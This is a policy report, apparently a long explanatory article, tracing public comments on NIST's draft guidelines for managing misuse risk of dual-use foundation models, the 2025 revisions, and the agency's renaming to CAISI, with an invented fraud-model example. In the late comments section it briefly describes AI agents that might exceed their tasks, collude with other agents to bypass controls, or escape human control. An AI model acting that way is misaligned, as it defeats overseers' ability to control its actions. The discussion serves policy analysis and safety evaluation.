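Jung wanted separate guidelines for open and closed models. Stanford researchers (Stanford HAI, 2024) wanted NIST to affirm that the guidelines should not discourage open release without evidence of marginal risk. MIRI, by contrast, wrote that developers may need to deploy powerful models only in ways they can reverse, such as through an API. Schuett and colleagues recognised large benefits from open models but wanted developers to keep a model closed if it is more capable than all existing ones.

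The Stanford researchers put the burden of proof on those who would restrict a model, and MIRI puts it on those who would release it. As long as nobody can measure marginal risk well, who bears that burden largely determines whether a model is released.

Ball also argued that no major security incident since the U.S. AI Safety Institute's creation had required open-source AI. That is evidence about the models of the time, but the institute was less than a year old, and NIST wanted developers to prepare for more capable models.

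Mozilla, which makes the open-source Firefox browser, argued that the cost of the practices put a disproportionate burden on everyone except a handful of very large AI companies. This is plausible, since a professional red team costs a small firm a larger share of its budget. But the cost objections included few figures. The letters from SIIA and the Chamber don't estimate what any practice would cost. The AI Alliance forecast that AI could add $10 trillion to global GDP, but that figure doesn't help estimate the cost of a red team.

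Although the AI Alliance criticised the draft, it accepted that open developers have duties. It wrote that they "can and should" identify the most significant misuse risks. It said they should red-team the model and adjust its training before release, then collect reports of harmful outputs and run a bounty programme for flaws afterwards.

### Other companies in the supply chain

The Chamber thought the draft's focus on the company that trains a model put "unrealistic responsibilities" on developers. The AI Alliance said that summarising a restaurant's lunch menu carries little risk and summarising threats from a terrorist organisation carries much more, although the technical task is the same. A developer cannot foresee every use, but the company that builds the application often knows what it is for.

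ICLE applied the legal principle of the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. For Marlpit's fraud profile, that might be the bank or marketplace that sees the payment. But only Marlpit can train the model to refuse before release or prevent the theft of its weights, so the principle supports sharing the work rather than excusing the developer. ICLE also described the draft as a broad liability framework. The draft is a voluntary guideline, although SIIA's Colorado example shows how guidance can become part of the law.

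Other groups wanted NIST to look beyond the developer. The Stanford researchers favoured similar guidance for other companies in the supply chain. The Center for American Progress (2024), a progressive think tank, wanted every objective to include recommendations specific to third parties before anyone implemented the guidance. The Princeton researchers wanted developers to help defend the places where attacks happen. For example, a developer could give the maintainers of critical software early access to a model so they can find and fix flaws before attackers do.

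The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, and Data & Society, a research institute, identified a measurement problem behind the dispute (CDT and Data & Society, 2024). They wrote that assessments of a foundation model often fail to predict the risks of products built on it. A tendency to tell users what they want to hear might matter if someone uses the model to influence political actions, but hardly in an app that sets reminders. Companies that adapt a model may also bypass its safeguards, intentionally or not. Giving those companies more duties would not solve the measurement problem, because someone would still have to work out how far the developer's results apply to the product.

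### Disclosure

Under the draft, developers would describe their evaluations in enough detail for others to reproduce them and publish regular reports on misuse risk. MIRI and the Chamber both supported "transparency". MIRI wanted documentation to be public by default, except for details that a review finds dangerous. The Chamber wanted NIST to clarify that it was not asking for the documents to be public.

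SIIA warned that public details about risks and safeguards could serve as a "roadmap" for attackers. The Frontier Model Forum added that published test questions can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the tests less useful. These are good reasons to withhold some material. SIIA also feared that companies would hesitate to release models if disclosure exposed them to legal liability, though people who want to hold companies to account may see that liability as a benefit.

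The Stanford researchers had the best evidence for more disclosure. They cited the May 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which found that only three of 14 major developers ran evaluations of intentional harm that outsiders could reproduce. They also cited a study in which changing only the format of the prompts moved a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. When formatting matters that much, a general description of the method is not enough to check a score. They wanted NIST to list what developers should report, including the prompts, the settings and any model that graded the answers.

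In one letter, commenters advised developers to treat test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users often find better techniques after release. They also noted that test questions leaking into the training data can make a model look more capable than it is.

The two sides were fairly close in practice. The Frontier Model Forum suggested publishing some test questions and withholding the rest. The Stanford researchers accepted partial release where full release would expose proprietary information. Schuett and colleagues proposed preparing several versions of a safety case for different readers. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) recommended clarifying who the documentation was for, which would probably have resolved much of the dispute.

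### Harms and models in scope

CDT and Data & Society objected that the draft leaves out bias and discrimination, since people can deliberately use a model to discriminate. They added that faked intimate images disproportionately target women and LGBTQ+ people, so a developer that ignores bias may choose safeguards that protect these groups poorly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024) argued that an attacker could plant a bias in a model that financial firms use, or extract personal data that the model memorised in training. Including these harms would make the guidelines more complete but give developers more to measure.

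The draft also didn't make clear which models the guidelines cover. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that fit the size and training parts of the executive order's definition. They thought few, if any, posed serious risks at the time. They proposed that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations do the most and other developers adopt a lighter version of the practices.

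Several commenters doubted that the model alone is the right thing to test. The Princeton researchers distinguished a model that writes about hacking from an AI agent that finds and attacks software flaws by itself. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* recommended assessing capabilities with and without extra tools. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) warned that misuse could spread through networks of AI systems. The Frontier Model Forum wanted developers to evaluate the whole product, including the safeguards around the model. Tools tend to make a model look more dangerous and safeguards tend to make it look safer, so a standard would have to specify which combination to test.

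### How far the comments are evidence

People who answer a request for comments are not a representative sample of people who know the subject. In a forum post, Abby Babby (2024) encouraged readers to write in "if you're excited about AI Governance". Trade groups employ people to respond to such requests, while a small developer or a bank's fraud team is less likely to hear of one or have time to answer.

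The letters are also not fully independent, and points they repeat from the same source are not separate findings. The shared NTIA sentence is one example. Another is that two of the five GovAI commenters had co-written the paper on risk thresholds that the draft cites. The Stanford and Princeton letters cite several of the same works, including some by people who signed one of the letters. Broad agreement can also come from vague wording, as it did with "marginal risk" and "transparency".

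Commenters' interests matter most when their statements benefit them. SIIA described efforts to understand and reduce misuse risk as "in their infancy". That may well be right, but it also supports lighter expectations for SIIA's members. The Frontier Model Forum's description of safety science as "relatively immature" is harder to interpret, because its members benefit if NIST expects less of them but also need customers and governments to trust their safety tests.

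A comment is more informative when it weakens the commenter's own case. MIRI had reason to present its numerical thresholds as workable, but wrote that nobody has a good way to check them. In *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted NIST to cover large biological models such as ESM3, which has up to 98 billion parameters and was trained on data from 2.78 billion proteins. Proof that such models increase the risk of misuse would have helped the center's argument, but it reported that no public studies had evaluated whether they do.

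The center also wrote that it is not yet clear how to safely test whether these models can design parts of a dangerous pathogen. A red team that tests a chatbot usually looks for dangerous information that experts already have, whereas one that tests a biological model might create a new design for a deadly virus. Confirming that the design works could mean making the virus. The center suggested using a harmless pathogen as a substitute, though it is unclear how well the results would apply to a dangerous one.

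Specific claims that others can check are useful whatever the commenter's motive. Anyone can repeat Ball's count of the safeguards or look for "risk threshold" in the draft's glossary. Whether NIST accepted a suggestion is a poorer guide to its merit. The AI Alliance later reported that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations, which is evidence of influence but doesn't show that the recommendations were right.

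The most useful comments would have come from people who had tried the practices. The letters from SIIA, the Chamber, MIRI and the Frontier Model Forum don't describe trying them, although the Forum's members had experience with safety evaluations. A company could have asked two teams to separately estimate the same model's effect on fraud, then reported how far apart their estimates were. It could also have reported how many hours its red team worked before finding a way past the safeguards. These results would have been useful even from a company that wanted weaker guidelines, because other developers could repeat the exercise.

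## What NIST changed in the second draft, January 2025

The U.S. AI Safety Institute released the second draft of its misuse guidelines on 15 January 2025, five days before President Trump rescinded the executive order that mandated them. Excluding notes, the document grew from 19 pages to 58, and three new appendices fill 33 of those. The draft keeps the seven objectives but has 20 practices instead of 21 and 94 recommendations instead of 83. The institute also added the word "voluntary" to the opening sentence and cited a second mandate, a presidential memorandum on national security from October 2024.

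NIST's announcement lists five updates: an appendix on measurement, two appendices on specific risks, more emphasis on marginal risk, changes to make the guidance fit open models better, and material for other organisations in the supply chain. NIST also removed or softened several of its firmest recommendations, but these changes are not on the list. The table shows where the wording changed most.

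| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk (2.1) | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile | Match expected capabilities to the measures that would manage their risk |
| Release (5.3) | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed"; otherwise modify, delay or cancel | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies"; if the risk is not adequately managed, decide whether to modify or delay |
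| Margin of safety (5.3) | Consider a gap between the estimated risk and the developer's tolerance | Consider a gap between the estimated risk and the risk expected in the real world |
| Halting development (3.2) | Estimate the risk from theft before development, and adjust or halt until it is within the thresholds | Adjust or halt on learning that the risk of unauthorised access has increased |
| Red teams (4.2) | Rely on independent external experts | Consider independence as one factor among several |
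| Accountability (7.2) | Inform independent people who can hold the developer to account | Inform other organisations in the supply chain, as appropriate |
| Incident reports (7.3) | Report incidents and hazards to incident databases | Report misuse incidents to third parties such as databases and other developers |
| Misuse scenarios in the introduction | Include "deception and obfuscation" | Leave this out |
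| Last resort (Appendix B) | Possibly not developing the model at all | Possibly delaying its development |

### Thresholds and release decisions

Under the 2024 draft, Marlpit, the invented company whose model might help amateur fraudsters, would have written down the largest increase in fraud it could accept. Under the 2025 draft, it would forecast how well the model will deceive strangers, then choose measures to match, such as training the model to refuse or checking users' identities. It would also document how it chose these measures and why they should be enough. An outsider would learn more about Marlpit's reasoning than before, but less about how much risk it accepts.

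This change is close to the capability thresholds that Schuett and colleagues had requested, which they defined by what a model can do and which safeguards are adequate for it. The institute paired capabilities with safeguards but did not adopt the threshold. Under the requested thresholds, Marlpit would decide in advance which test result calls for stronger safeguards. Under the 2025 draft, it should plan what to do if its safeguards prove inadequate, but it need not specify which result would show that.

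Under the second draft, developers should still consider their "risk tolerances", and the documentation for a release should still include the basis for concluding that the risk was within them. But no practice now calls for developers to determine their tolerances. The institute dropped the term "risk threshold" from its practices and left "risk tolerance" undefined, despite the complaint from Schuett and colleagues.

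The softer wording on release matters most when the safeguards fall short. Suppose Marlpit privately considers a five-point rise in the chance of large fraud losses tolerable, but estimates an eight-point rise even with safeguards. The 2024 wording rules out release. The 2025 wording calls for Marlpit to decide whether to modify or delay the release, so Marlpit could decide to do neither and still follow it literally. However, Marlpit could not honestly complete the documentation, because the risk would exceed its tolerance.

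SIIA, the software trade association, had objected to this part of the first draft. It wrote that the recommendations would be extremely difficult for any developer to carry out, and that people would take "managing" a risk to mean reducing the chance of harm to zero. Schuett and colleagues had wanted a stricter rule, under which developers would release the most capable models only after a safety case passed internal review. The new wording is closer to SIIA's position.

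The margin of safety also changed. It used to separate Marlpit's estimate from its limit, and now it allows for the difference between the estimate and what happens after release, when criminals have had time to learn. If Marlpit estimates a rise of four points and expects that learning to add two, it should plan for six. This is arguably better, because it ties the margin to a particular source of error. But Marlpit then needs a limit to compare the six points with, and the recommendation no longer mentions one.

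The 2025 draft keeps the recommendation to halt development but changes when it applies. NIST deleted the practice of comparing the risk of theft with the developer's risk tolerance before starting work. The draft still recommends developing a model that has to stay secret only when the risk of unauthorised access is "sufficiently mitigated". After that, the developer should adjust or halt if it learns that the risk has increased. A developer that has poor security throughout, and never learns of any increase, might therefore never meet the condition for halting.

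### Tests and outside scrutiny

Marlpit could now use its own staff as the red team if it had considered their independence. Employees may know the system better than outsiders, and a small company may struggle to pay a specialist firm. But employees may also be reluctant to find a flaw that would delay their employer's product. NIST did not explain the change in its announcement.

The 2025 draft also weakened two related requirements. It has developers evaluate whether an adequately resourced team can misuse the model, but no longer makes the team's failure a condition for concluding that misuse is unlikely. Developers no longer need to state how long a red team's results will remain valid.

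Other changes make the tests stricter. If a red team works on a safe substitute task, that task should be at least as easy as the real harm. For example, if a team fails to make Marlpit's model run a three-month romance scam, the model might still be able to run a five-minute scam over free furniture. Testers should also "maximize" the model's performance by adjusting its prompts, adding software tools or training it further, whereas the first draft had them test "reasonably optimized" systems. Developers should consider testing the model without safeguards, with safeguards and inside a finished product, which would partly settle commenters' dispute about which version to test.

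The second draft made the accountability practice much weaker, because it no longer asks developers to inform the independent people whom the U.S. AI Safety Institute had included in 2024. The stated purpose of sharing information is now to advance the science of AI safety, and the recipients are other developers, companies that deploy the model and other organisations in the supply chain. A summary of possible deficiencies in risk management is now "for internal use".

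The 2025 draft also no longer has developers document their forecasts alongside later measurements, which was a useful check on the forecasts. Instead, it has them compare past risk predictions with the actual effects of similar models already in use, where that information is available. This comparison is closer to real harm, but readers may no longer learn how accurate Marlpit's forecasts about its own model were.

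### Deception, incidents and the state of the science

The first draft's introduction listed aid to "deception and obfuscation" among the ways people can misuse a model. The second draft drops it from that list, although the phrase remains in the executive order's definition, which the draft reproduces. There it describes a model escaping human control, which can happen without any human wrongdoing. The institute may have removed it from the list of misuses for that reason, but this is a guess. For Marlpit, the deletion removes the listed scenario closest to fraud. The second draft does mention fraud in its table of safeguards, which suggests working with other organisations to protect people against it.

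The Center for Data Innovation had recommended including incident reporting, but the first draft already included it. The second draft adds other developers as recipients of the reports but no longer mentions hazards, meaning dangers that have not yet hurt anyone. Schuett and colleagues had wanted reports to cover near misses so that companies could learn from them. The institute partly filled this gap by widening its practice on internal reporting to cover concerns from the public about flaws in a model.

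The institute's broadest concession about the draft's limits is a new footnote, which says that some objectives may be "difficult to fully achieve based on the state of the science". In those cases, the practices may help a developer make progress towards an objective without ensuring that the developer achieves it. The institute thereby accepted the general point that SIIA and MIRI had made, but the footnote does not specify which objectives it applies to, so Marlpit could cite it for any of them. The institute also changed "aspirational" to "target" in describing the objectives as outcomes, which moves away from SIIA's wording.

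### Marginal risk

In the first draft, comparing a model with existing tools was only one step in assessing impact. The second draft names marginal risk and makes it part of the whole document's scope, which now covers "the additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces". The baseline for measuring this risk includes existing models and other digital tools.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose lone fraudsters make 1,000 attempts a year and each successful attempt costs the victim $50,000.

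| Tools the fraudsters can use | Success rate | Successful frauds a year | Losses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI models | 2% | 20 | $1 million |
| Rival models only | 2.9% | 29 | $1.45 million |
| Marlpit's model as well | 3% | 30 | $1.5 million |

If there are no rival models, the total risk with Marlpit's model is $1.5 million a year, but the marginal risk is only $500,000, because fraudsters would have taken $1 million anyway. If Marlpit has a limit of $1 million, its model exceeds the limit on total risk but not on marginal risk. If rival models have already raised the success rate to 2.9%, the marginal risk of Marlpit's model falls to $50,000.

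There is a good case for using marginal risk. Losses were $1 million before anyone used AI, so a $1 million limit on total risk would block any model that led to even one more successful fraud. Marlpit would in effect be held responsible for crimes it could not prevent. Once rival models are available, withholding its own would prevent one fraud a year and deprive all its honest customers of the model. Considering marginal risk also helps developers choose which threats to study. The draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse notes that some actors already have a high chance of success without a model, so access to one matters less in their case.

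The main objection is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If five developers in turn each released a model that raised the success rate by two percentage points, annual losses would rise from $1 million to $6 million, even though each developer stayed within a $1 million limit on marginal risk.

The baseline can also fall. If Marlpit's rivals improved their safeguards and the success rate without Marlpit's model dropped to 2.1%, the model's marginal risk would rise from $50,000 to $450,000, even though the model had not changed. The draft recommends updating estimates when the wider situation changes, so Marlpit should notice the increase. But if it had already published the model's weights, it could not withdraw them.

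One alternative is to fix the baseline, for example at the tools people had before the first capable chatbots. Marlpit's model would then have a marginal risk of $500,000 whatever its rivals did. This would show how much AI had added to fraud overall, which would matter to a government responsible for the total. The moving baseline is more relevant to a single release decision because it shows how much harm Marlpit could prevent by withholding its model. A developer could report both figures with little extra work, but the draft doesn't recommend doing so.

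The draft isn't fully consistent about the baseline either. The main text includes existing models in it. The chemical and biological appendix gives internet use as an example of a baseline for uplift studies. The cyber appendix starts from the current costs of a type of crime, which already include crimes committed with AI. Marlpit could therefore find a marginal risk of $500,000 if its comparison group had only a search engine, but $50,000 if the group could also use rival models.

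The cyber appendix works through its own example, in which a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. An attack that took ten hours now takes eight, so the attacker can make 25% more attempts in the same time. If everything else stays the same, harm rises to 1.25 times the baseline, so the model's marginal risk is a quarter of the baseline.

With Marlpit's figures, 1,250 attempts at the original 2% success rate would cost victims $1.25 million, or $250,000 more than before. If the model also raised the success rate to 3%, losses would reach $1.875 million. Together, the two effects add $875,000, more than the $750,000 sum of their separate effects, because the extra attempts also succeed more often. The institute warns that real effects are unlikely to be this simple. Additional targets may be harder to attack, which would lower the total, while cheaper attacks may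 attract more criminals, which would raise it.

### A classification of measurements

The second draft adds Appendix C, which sorts tests of misuse risk by five features. The table lists the options for each feature and shows which apply to the two fraud tests that Marlpit considered under the first draft: Mai and colleagues' requests for advice and Squire's simulated furniture scam.

| Feature | Options in Appendix C | Mai and colleagues | Squire |
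|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Questions and answers, with or without tools; a computer environment; contact with people; physical equipment; a simulation | Questions and answers | Simulation |
| Grading | Known correct answers; judgement against a scoring guide; an effect on the environment | Scoring guide | Effect: whether the buyer paid |
| Human involvement | The AI system alone; a person using it | System alone | System alone |
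| Conclusion | Absolute performance; performance relative to another model or to people | Mainly relative | Mainly relative, because the buyer was a model |
| Closeness to the real misuse | Close match; safe substitute; one part of the task; a task needing similar skills; a simpler task | One part: advice for a criminal | Safe substitute for the whole scam |

The classification makes it easier to see why the two tests gave such different results, and that neither measured how much a model helps a human fraudster, the subject of Marlpit's threat profile. To measure that, Marlpit would need an uplift study. For example, volunteers with no sales experience could try to persuade other volunteers to hand over play money, with only half of the persuaders using the model. The institute considers such studies the only way to get a directly meaningful result when a task does not divide neatly between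 the person and the model.

Uplift studies can be expensive. The chemical and biological appendix recommends recruiting enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. If Marlpit wanted an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 2% to 3%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need about 3,800 attempts in each group. An easier task with higher success rates would require far fewer, but Marlpit would then have to argue that the result also applied to real fraud.

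The draft lets developers start with tests that are easy to run and stop if the results are reassuring, because a model that fails at a task much simpler than the real misuse, or at one necessary part of it, will probably fail at the misuse too. If the model succeeds, the developer has learned little about the danger and needs a harder test.

Such reassurance was already becoming hard to get. The chemical and biological appendix reports that leading models often matched human experts on the simpler tasks, so tests of those tasks were often of limited use. A developer would then need tests closer to the real misuse, which are slower, more expensive and sometimes dangerous. According to the appendix, laboratory work is usually the most reliable evidence, but it recommends harmless substitutes for any work that would involve making a dangerous agent.

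Appendix C improves on the first draft by giving developers and auditors shared names for kinds of tests. It is not a testing standard, because it does not specify which combination of tests is enough for a given risk or what score should cause concern. Two companies could use the same terms for tests of very different difficulty. The institute presents the table as a partial overview and expects it to change.

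### The appendices on particular dangers

The other two new appendices apply the guidelines to chemical and biological misuse and to cyberattacks. Both cover identifying the risk, measuring the relevant capabilities and managing the risk, and list opportunities and challenges for each stage. Most of their advice describes what organisations "can" or "may" do, which is weaker than the "should" in parts of the main text.

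The chemical and biological appendix divides the work between companies, which know their models, and government agencies, which have information about possible attackers that they cannot publish. A developer would choose which scenarios to study in depth by considering how severe the harm could be, how much the model adds to what an actor could already do, and how likely the model is to remove a particular obstacle.

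The appendix then describes four kinds of evaluation: automated question sets, requests for help with specific tasks, assessment by experts, and uplift studies. For each, it lists design considerations and details to disclose, such as the experts' backgrounds or how the developer chose its sample size. The draft gives few rules for interpreting results, but one is that developers should err on the side of caution when tests conflict.

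A table in the appendix sorts capabilities into seven categories and lists their possible benefits and risks. Some capabilities are mostly harmful, some have serious uses and serious dangers, and others have many legitimate uses with some potential for misuse. The appendix suggests stricter access controls for the more dangerous capabilities. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) welcomed what it called more robust guidance on weighing a model's benefits against its risks. The table probably helps more with that than the main text, which has developers consider the costs and benefits of safeguards but doesn't explain how to compare them with a model's risks.

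The cyber appendix can recommend more direct tests, because evaluators can build an isolated computer network and see whether a model breaks into it. It covers how wide a range of tasks to test, how to get the best performance out of a model, how to account for the cost of running it, and how to avoid test material that was in the model's training data. It also notes that automated tests of a model's ability to deceive people are less mature than tests of its ability to attack software, because they have to account for how people respond. This weakness affects Marlpit.

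In the cyber appendix, the institute acknowledges that safeguards are difficult to design because it is hard to tell attackers from defenders. Someone asking a model to find flaws in a program may want to fix them or exploit them, and the request can look identical. One suggested response is to give trusted defenders access first. But the institute notes that organisations are often slow to install fixes and that some old systems can no longer receive them, so early access may help defenders less than it seems.

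Both appendices include a note that some section numbers and cross-references may not match the main text. The chemical and biological appendix refers to the table of safeguards by its 2024 title. This suggests that the institute wrote the parts separately or had little time to combine them, although NIST has not said so.

### Who influenced the changes

NIST did not connect any change to a particular letter in its announcement, so matching requests with changes is only a rough guide to influence. A match is more convincing when the request was specific and the change appeared in the same place.

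Schuett and colleagues proposed adding physical security to the practice on organisational plans, and the second draft does so. This small change is the closest match to their proposals. They also wanted the guidelines to align with safety commitments that companies had made at a summit in Seoul and with a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. The second draft suggests aligning transparency reports with both. They asked whether risk estimates should use numbers or descriptions, and the institute suggested considering both, if possible.

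The new section on the supply chain could have come from many sources. SIIA and the AI Alliance had wanted guidance for organisations beyond the original developer, and Schuett and colleagues had wanted more on the companies that supply computing power. The section suggests steps for eight groups, from cloud companies and app stores to academics, government agencies and the public. For example, a site that hosts models can write terms of service that discourage misuse and watch for violations. Unlike the practices for developers, these steps come without lists of documents, so an outsider would find it harder to check whether anyone had followed them.

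The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) welcomes this section and several other changes that match the group's earlier feedback. Princeton CITP had wanted developers to work with the people who defend likely targets, and the table of safeguards now includes a row on this. SIIA, Jung and many others asked for more emphasis on marginal risk, so that change can't be attributed to any single letter.

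The second draft has more safeguards that developers of open models can use. Ball had said the first draft treated open-source AI as an "inconvenient afterthought". At least eight of the second draft's 20 example safeguards suit a company that publishes its weights, up from four of 14 in the first. Of those eight, four concern training, three involve working with outside defenders, and one is a way for people to report misuse of a published model. The heading of the objective on theft now includes the words "if necessary", which allows for open models.

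The institute followed other requests only in part. IAPS had asked it to reorganise the objectives around the stages of a model's life, but the second draft keeps the seven objectives and adds a diagram that places them in those stages. Schuett and colleagues had asked that developers of the most capable models do more than others. The institute instead wrote that practices may vary with a developer's size and resources, which helps small companies, although they can still build dangerous models.

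A close match between a letter and a change does not prove that the letter caused the change. The institute also ran a consortium of outside organisations, and Schuett belonged to one of its task forces. SIIA had urged NIST to work closely with that task force before finishing the guidelines. Some suggestions may therefore have reached the institute through meetings that left no public record, or its staff may have had the same ideas independently.

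## The second round of comments and what became of the draft

Comments on the second draft were due on 15 March 2025, under docket number NIST-2025-0001. At least five submissions are public, in full or in summary. Two come from organisations that work on biology, and the others from a civil-liberties group, a security think tank and an AI safety advocacy group.

None of the five comments comes from an AI company, a trade group or a supporter of open models, although such groups wrote many of the most critical letters in 2024. These groups may have sent letters to the docket without publishing them elsewhere. The closest thing to an assessment from them is the AI Alliance's remark that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

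### Disputes that the second draft settled

Many commenters had wanted NIST to say more about organisations other than the company that trains a model. CDT praised the new material on those organisations as "clear, actionable recommendations".

In its joint letter with Data & Society, CDT had also objected that the first draft left out bias and discrimination. The second draft still leaves them out but is more explicit about its limited scope. CDT accepted this because a single document cannot practically cover every risk. It wanted developers to keep working on the excluded risks using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its companion on generative AI.

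NIST moved towards its critics' position on marginal risk. TechFreedom, the think tank behind Jung's letter, had advised NIST to adopt the NTIA's analysis of marginal risks and benefits. In the second draft, NIST adopted the part about risks much more fully than the part about benefits. In its letter, CDT does not object to the change, but the groups most likely to want NIST to go further are not among the five.

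### Disputes that persisted

The second draft had dropped the practice of setting a threshold, and the Center for AI Policy wanted NIST to recommend that companies decide what level of risk is unacceptable before they measure it. Suppose Marlpit, the invented company, measures first and finds that its model raises the chance of large fraud losses by eight percentage points. If its managers have already announced a launch date, they only have to persuade themselves that nine points is tolerable. They would have to explain the change if they had written down a limit of five points beforehand.

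The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *NIST AI 800-1 2PD, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) makes a related request that NIST link safeguards to levels of risk or harm. For example, Marlpit could commit to checking users' identities if the rise is above two points and to withholding the model if it is above five. Neither request solves the problem MIRI raised in 2024, that nobody has a good way to tell whether a model has crossed such a line. But a developer can write down a limit before it can measure accurately, and outsiders can later check whether the developer changed that limit.

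The purpose of the documentation was also still unclear. The Center for AI Policy had raised this in the first round and now wanted NIST to clarify which documents developers should share beyond their public reports. CDT wanted NIST to give the reason for each document, because the best format depends on who will read it. Marlpit's engineers need the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, while a bank needs to know what kind of scam to expect. CDT also recommended that developers consult the readers, since documents written without their intended use in mind tend not to meet readers' needs.

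The second draft treated a red team's independence as only one factor to consider. CDT wanted developers to consult independent experts when they write threat profiles and design tests, include them in red teams, and give independent evaluators access to a model before release, because employees have a strong interest in the result. CDT accepted that some work needs secret information that a company cannot safely share, so it objected only to relying entirely on insiders. It also wanted NIST to clarify that the experts could be social scientists. For Marlpit, a criminologist who knows how scammers choose their victims might be more useful than another programmer.

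The longest-running dispute was about AI models trained on biological data, such as protein sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security again wanted NIST to cover the largest of these models. It pointed out that the new appendix describes the design of novel biological agents as an important threat and links this ability mainly to specialised biological models. Yet most of the guidelines are written for general-purpose models.

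NIST had opened a separate request for information on chemical and biological models in October 2024, and the center wanted the misuse guidelines to refer to any resulting guidance. *Response to RFI on NIST AISI's Draft Document* (2025), from the engineering biology consortium EBRC, supports the second draft but recommends more work on the risks of specialised design tools. The disagreement with NIST was therefore partly about which document should cover these models. Researchers also still had to work out what the risks were, which was the harder problem.

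### New requests

The draft's new appendix on chemical and biological misuse recommends documenting how a safeguard will reduce risk. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security objected that developers do not know which safeguards reduce risk. It proposed adding groups to uplift studies so that some participants use a model with few safeguards and others use versions with more.

This is a good design, but it would need many attempts when the events are rare. Marlpit needed about 3,800 attempts in each group to detect a rise in the fraud success rate from 2% to 3%. If a safeguard reduced the rate from 3% to 2.5%, Marlpit would need about 16,800 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the difference.

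The center also wanted NIST to advise developers firmly against making dangerous, transmissible agents as a test. The draft says only that organisations "typically find it valuable" to use safe substitutes. The center worried that making the agents could lead to accidents, or to written protocols that could help someone else make them. It had warned in 2024 that developers might feel pressure to confirm in the laboratory that a red team's finding was dangerous. If NIST followed the center's advice, a standard for the most dangerous agents would have to rely on indirect evidence, however much testing methods improved.

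Three of the center's other requests concern what developers should look for:

- Developers should test whether a general-purpose model can help a non-expert operate a specialised biological one. The specialised model may be able to design a worse virus, but it is often hard to use.
- They should consider extinct pathogens such as smallpox. People have no natural immunity to these, and instructions already exist, so an attacker would not need an advanced biological model.
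- They should pay more attention to accidents. A model might, for example, give a well-meaning researcher instructions for making a supposedly harmless substance that turns out to be toxic.

The request about accidents does not fit the guidelines' definition of misuse, which covers only deliberate harm. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, raise the same problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) recommends treating a model as a possible insider threat, like an employee who abuses their access. An agent with permission to work on a company's systems might go beyond its task or collude with other agents to bypass controls. The institute called this area of research underdeveloped.

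The Center for AI Policy wanted NIST to cover misalignment and loss of control in a separate document. That seems better, because a threat profile starts with a human actor and their goal, and neither exists when the model itself causes the harm. But some measures, such as limiting which systems an agent can access, would belong in both documents.

The Institute for Security and Technology also proposed a new practice of studying which misuse developers detect, which they initially miss and why safeguards fail. Scams that a filter misses are hard to count, but Marlpit could estimate their number by staging 200 scams on its own service. If the filter caught 120 of them, its detection rate would be 60%. If it also caught 300 real scams that month, there were probably about 500 real scams in total. That estimate would be too low if real scammers were better than Marlpit's staff at avoiding the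 filter.

More monitoring can reduce users' privacy. CDT opposed indiscriminate access to users' conversations and wanted NIST to encourage methods that show a developer only anonymised, aggregated prompts. It reported that at least one major developer had begun to build such methods. Marlpit could use them to see that furniture scams were increasing, but would need a further, targeted step to find the accounts responsible.

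The Center for AI Policy wanted incident reports to include security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. This would matter if someone stole Marlpit's weights, because the first fraud might come months later. It also wanted companies to promise not to retaliate against employees who raise safety concerns in good faith. Finally, it wanted NIST to add examples of ways to release a model with different levels of access.

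Adding a few sentences would meet most of these requests. The main exceptions are the requests for evidence on safeguards and for guidance on biological models and AI agents, which would take research.

### The new administration and the new name

President Trump revoked the order behind the guidelines in January 2025. This left the draft's future undecided, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute had also cited a presidential memorandum as a mandate. The revocation also left the institute in place. NIST updated its announcement on 4 February and still invited comments until 15 March.

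The commenters were nevertheless writing to an office with an uncertain future. Fortune (2025) cited reports in February that the administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees, and judged that the AI Safety Institute was "effectively done for anyway". The institute survived, but under a different name.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that standards would no longer limit innovators, though the misuse guidelines were already voluntary.

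The center's new tasks overlapped with its old ones. It would still develop guidelines, now on measuring and improving the security of AI systems. It would also test models for risks to national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, which the second draft covers in its two appendices on particular dangers. But the draft also calls for developers to plan for capabilities that no model has yet shown, and the word "demonstrable" suggests less interest in that. The center would also assess foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology.

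Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name. The list of tasks supports MacKenzie's view on testing but Carvao's on the misuse guidelines, because it omits advising developers on when a model is too risky to release.

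The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, with more than 90 recommended actions. NIST was responsible for, or involved in, more than 25 of them. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed ten, including these:

- support the science of measuring and evaluating AI models;
- build and maintain evaluations related to national security;
- study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers;
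- help federal agencies evaluate AI systems themselves;
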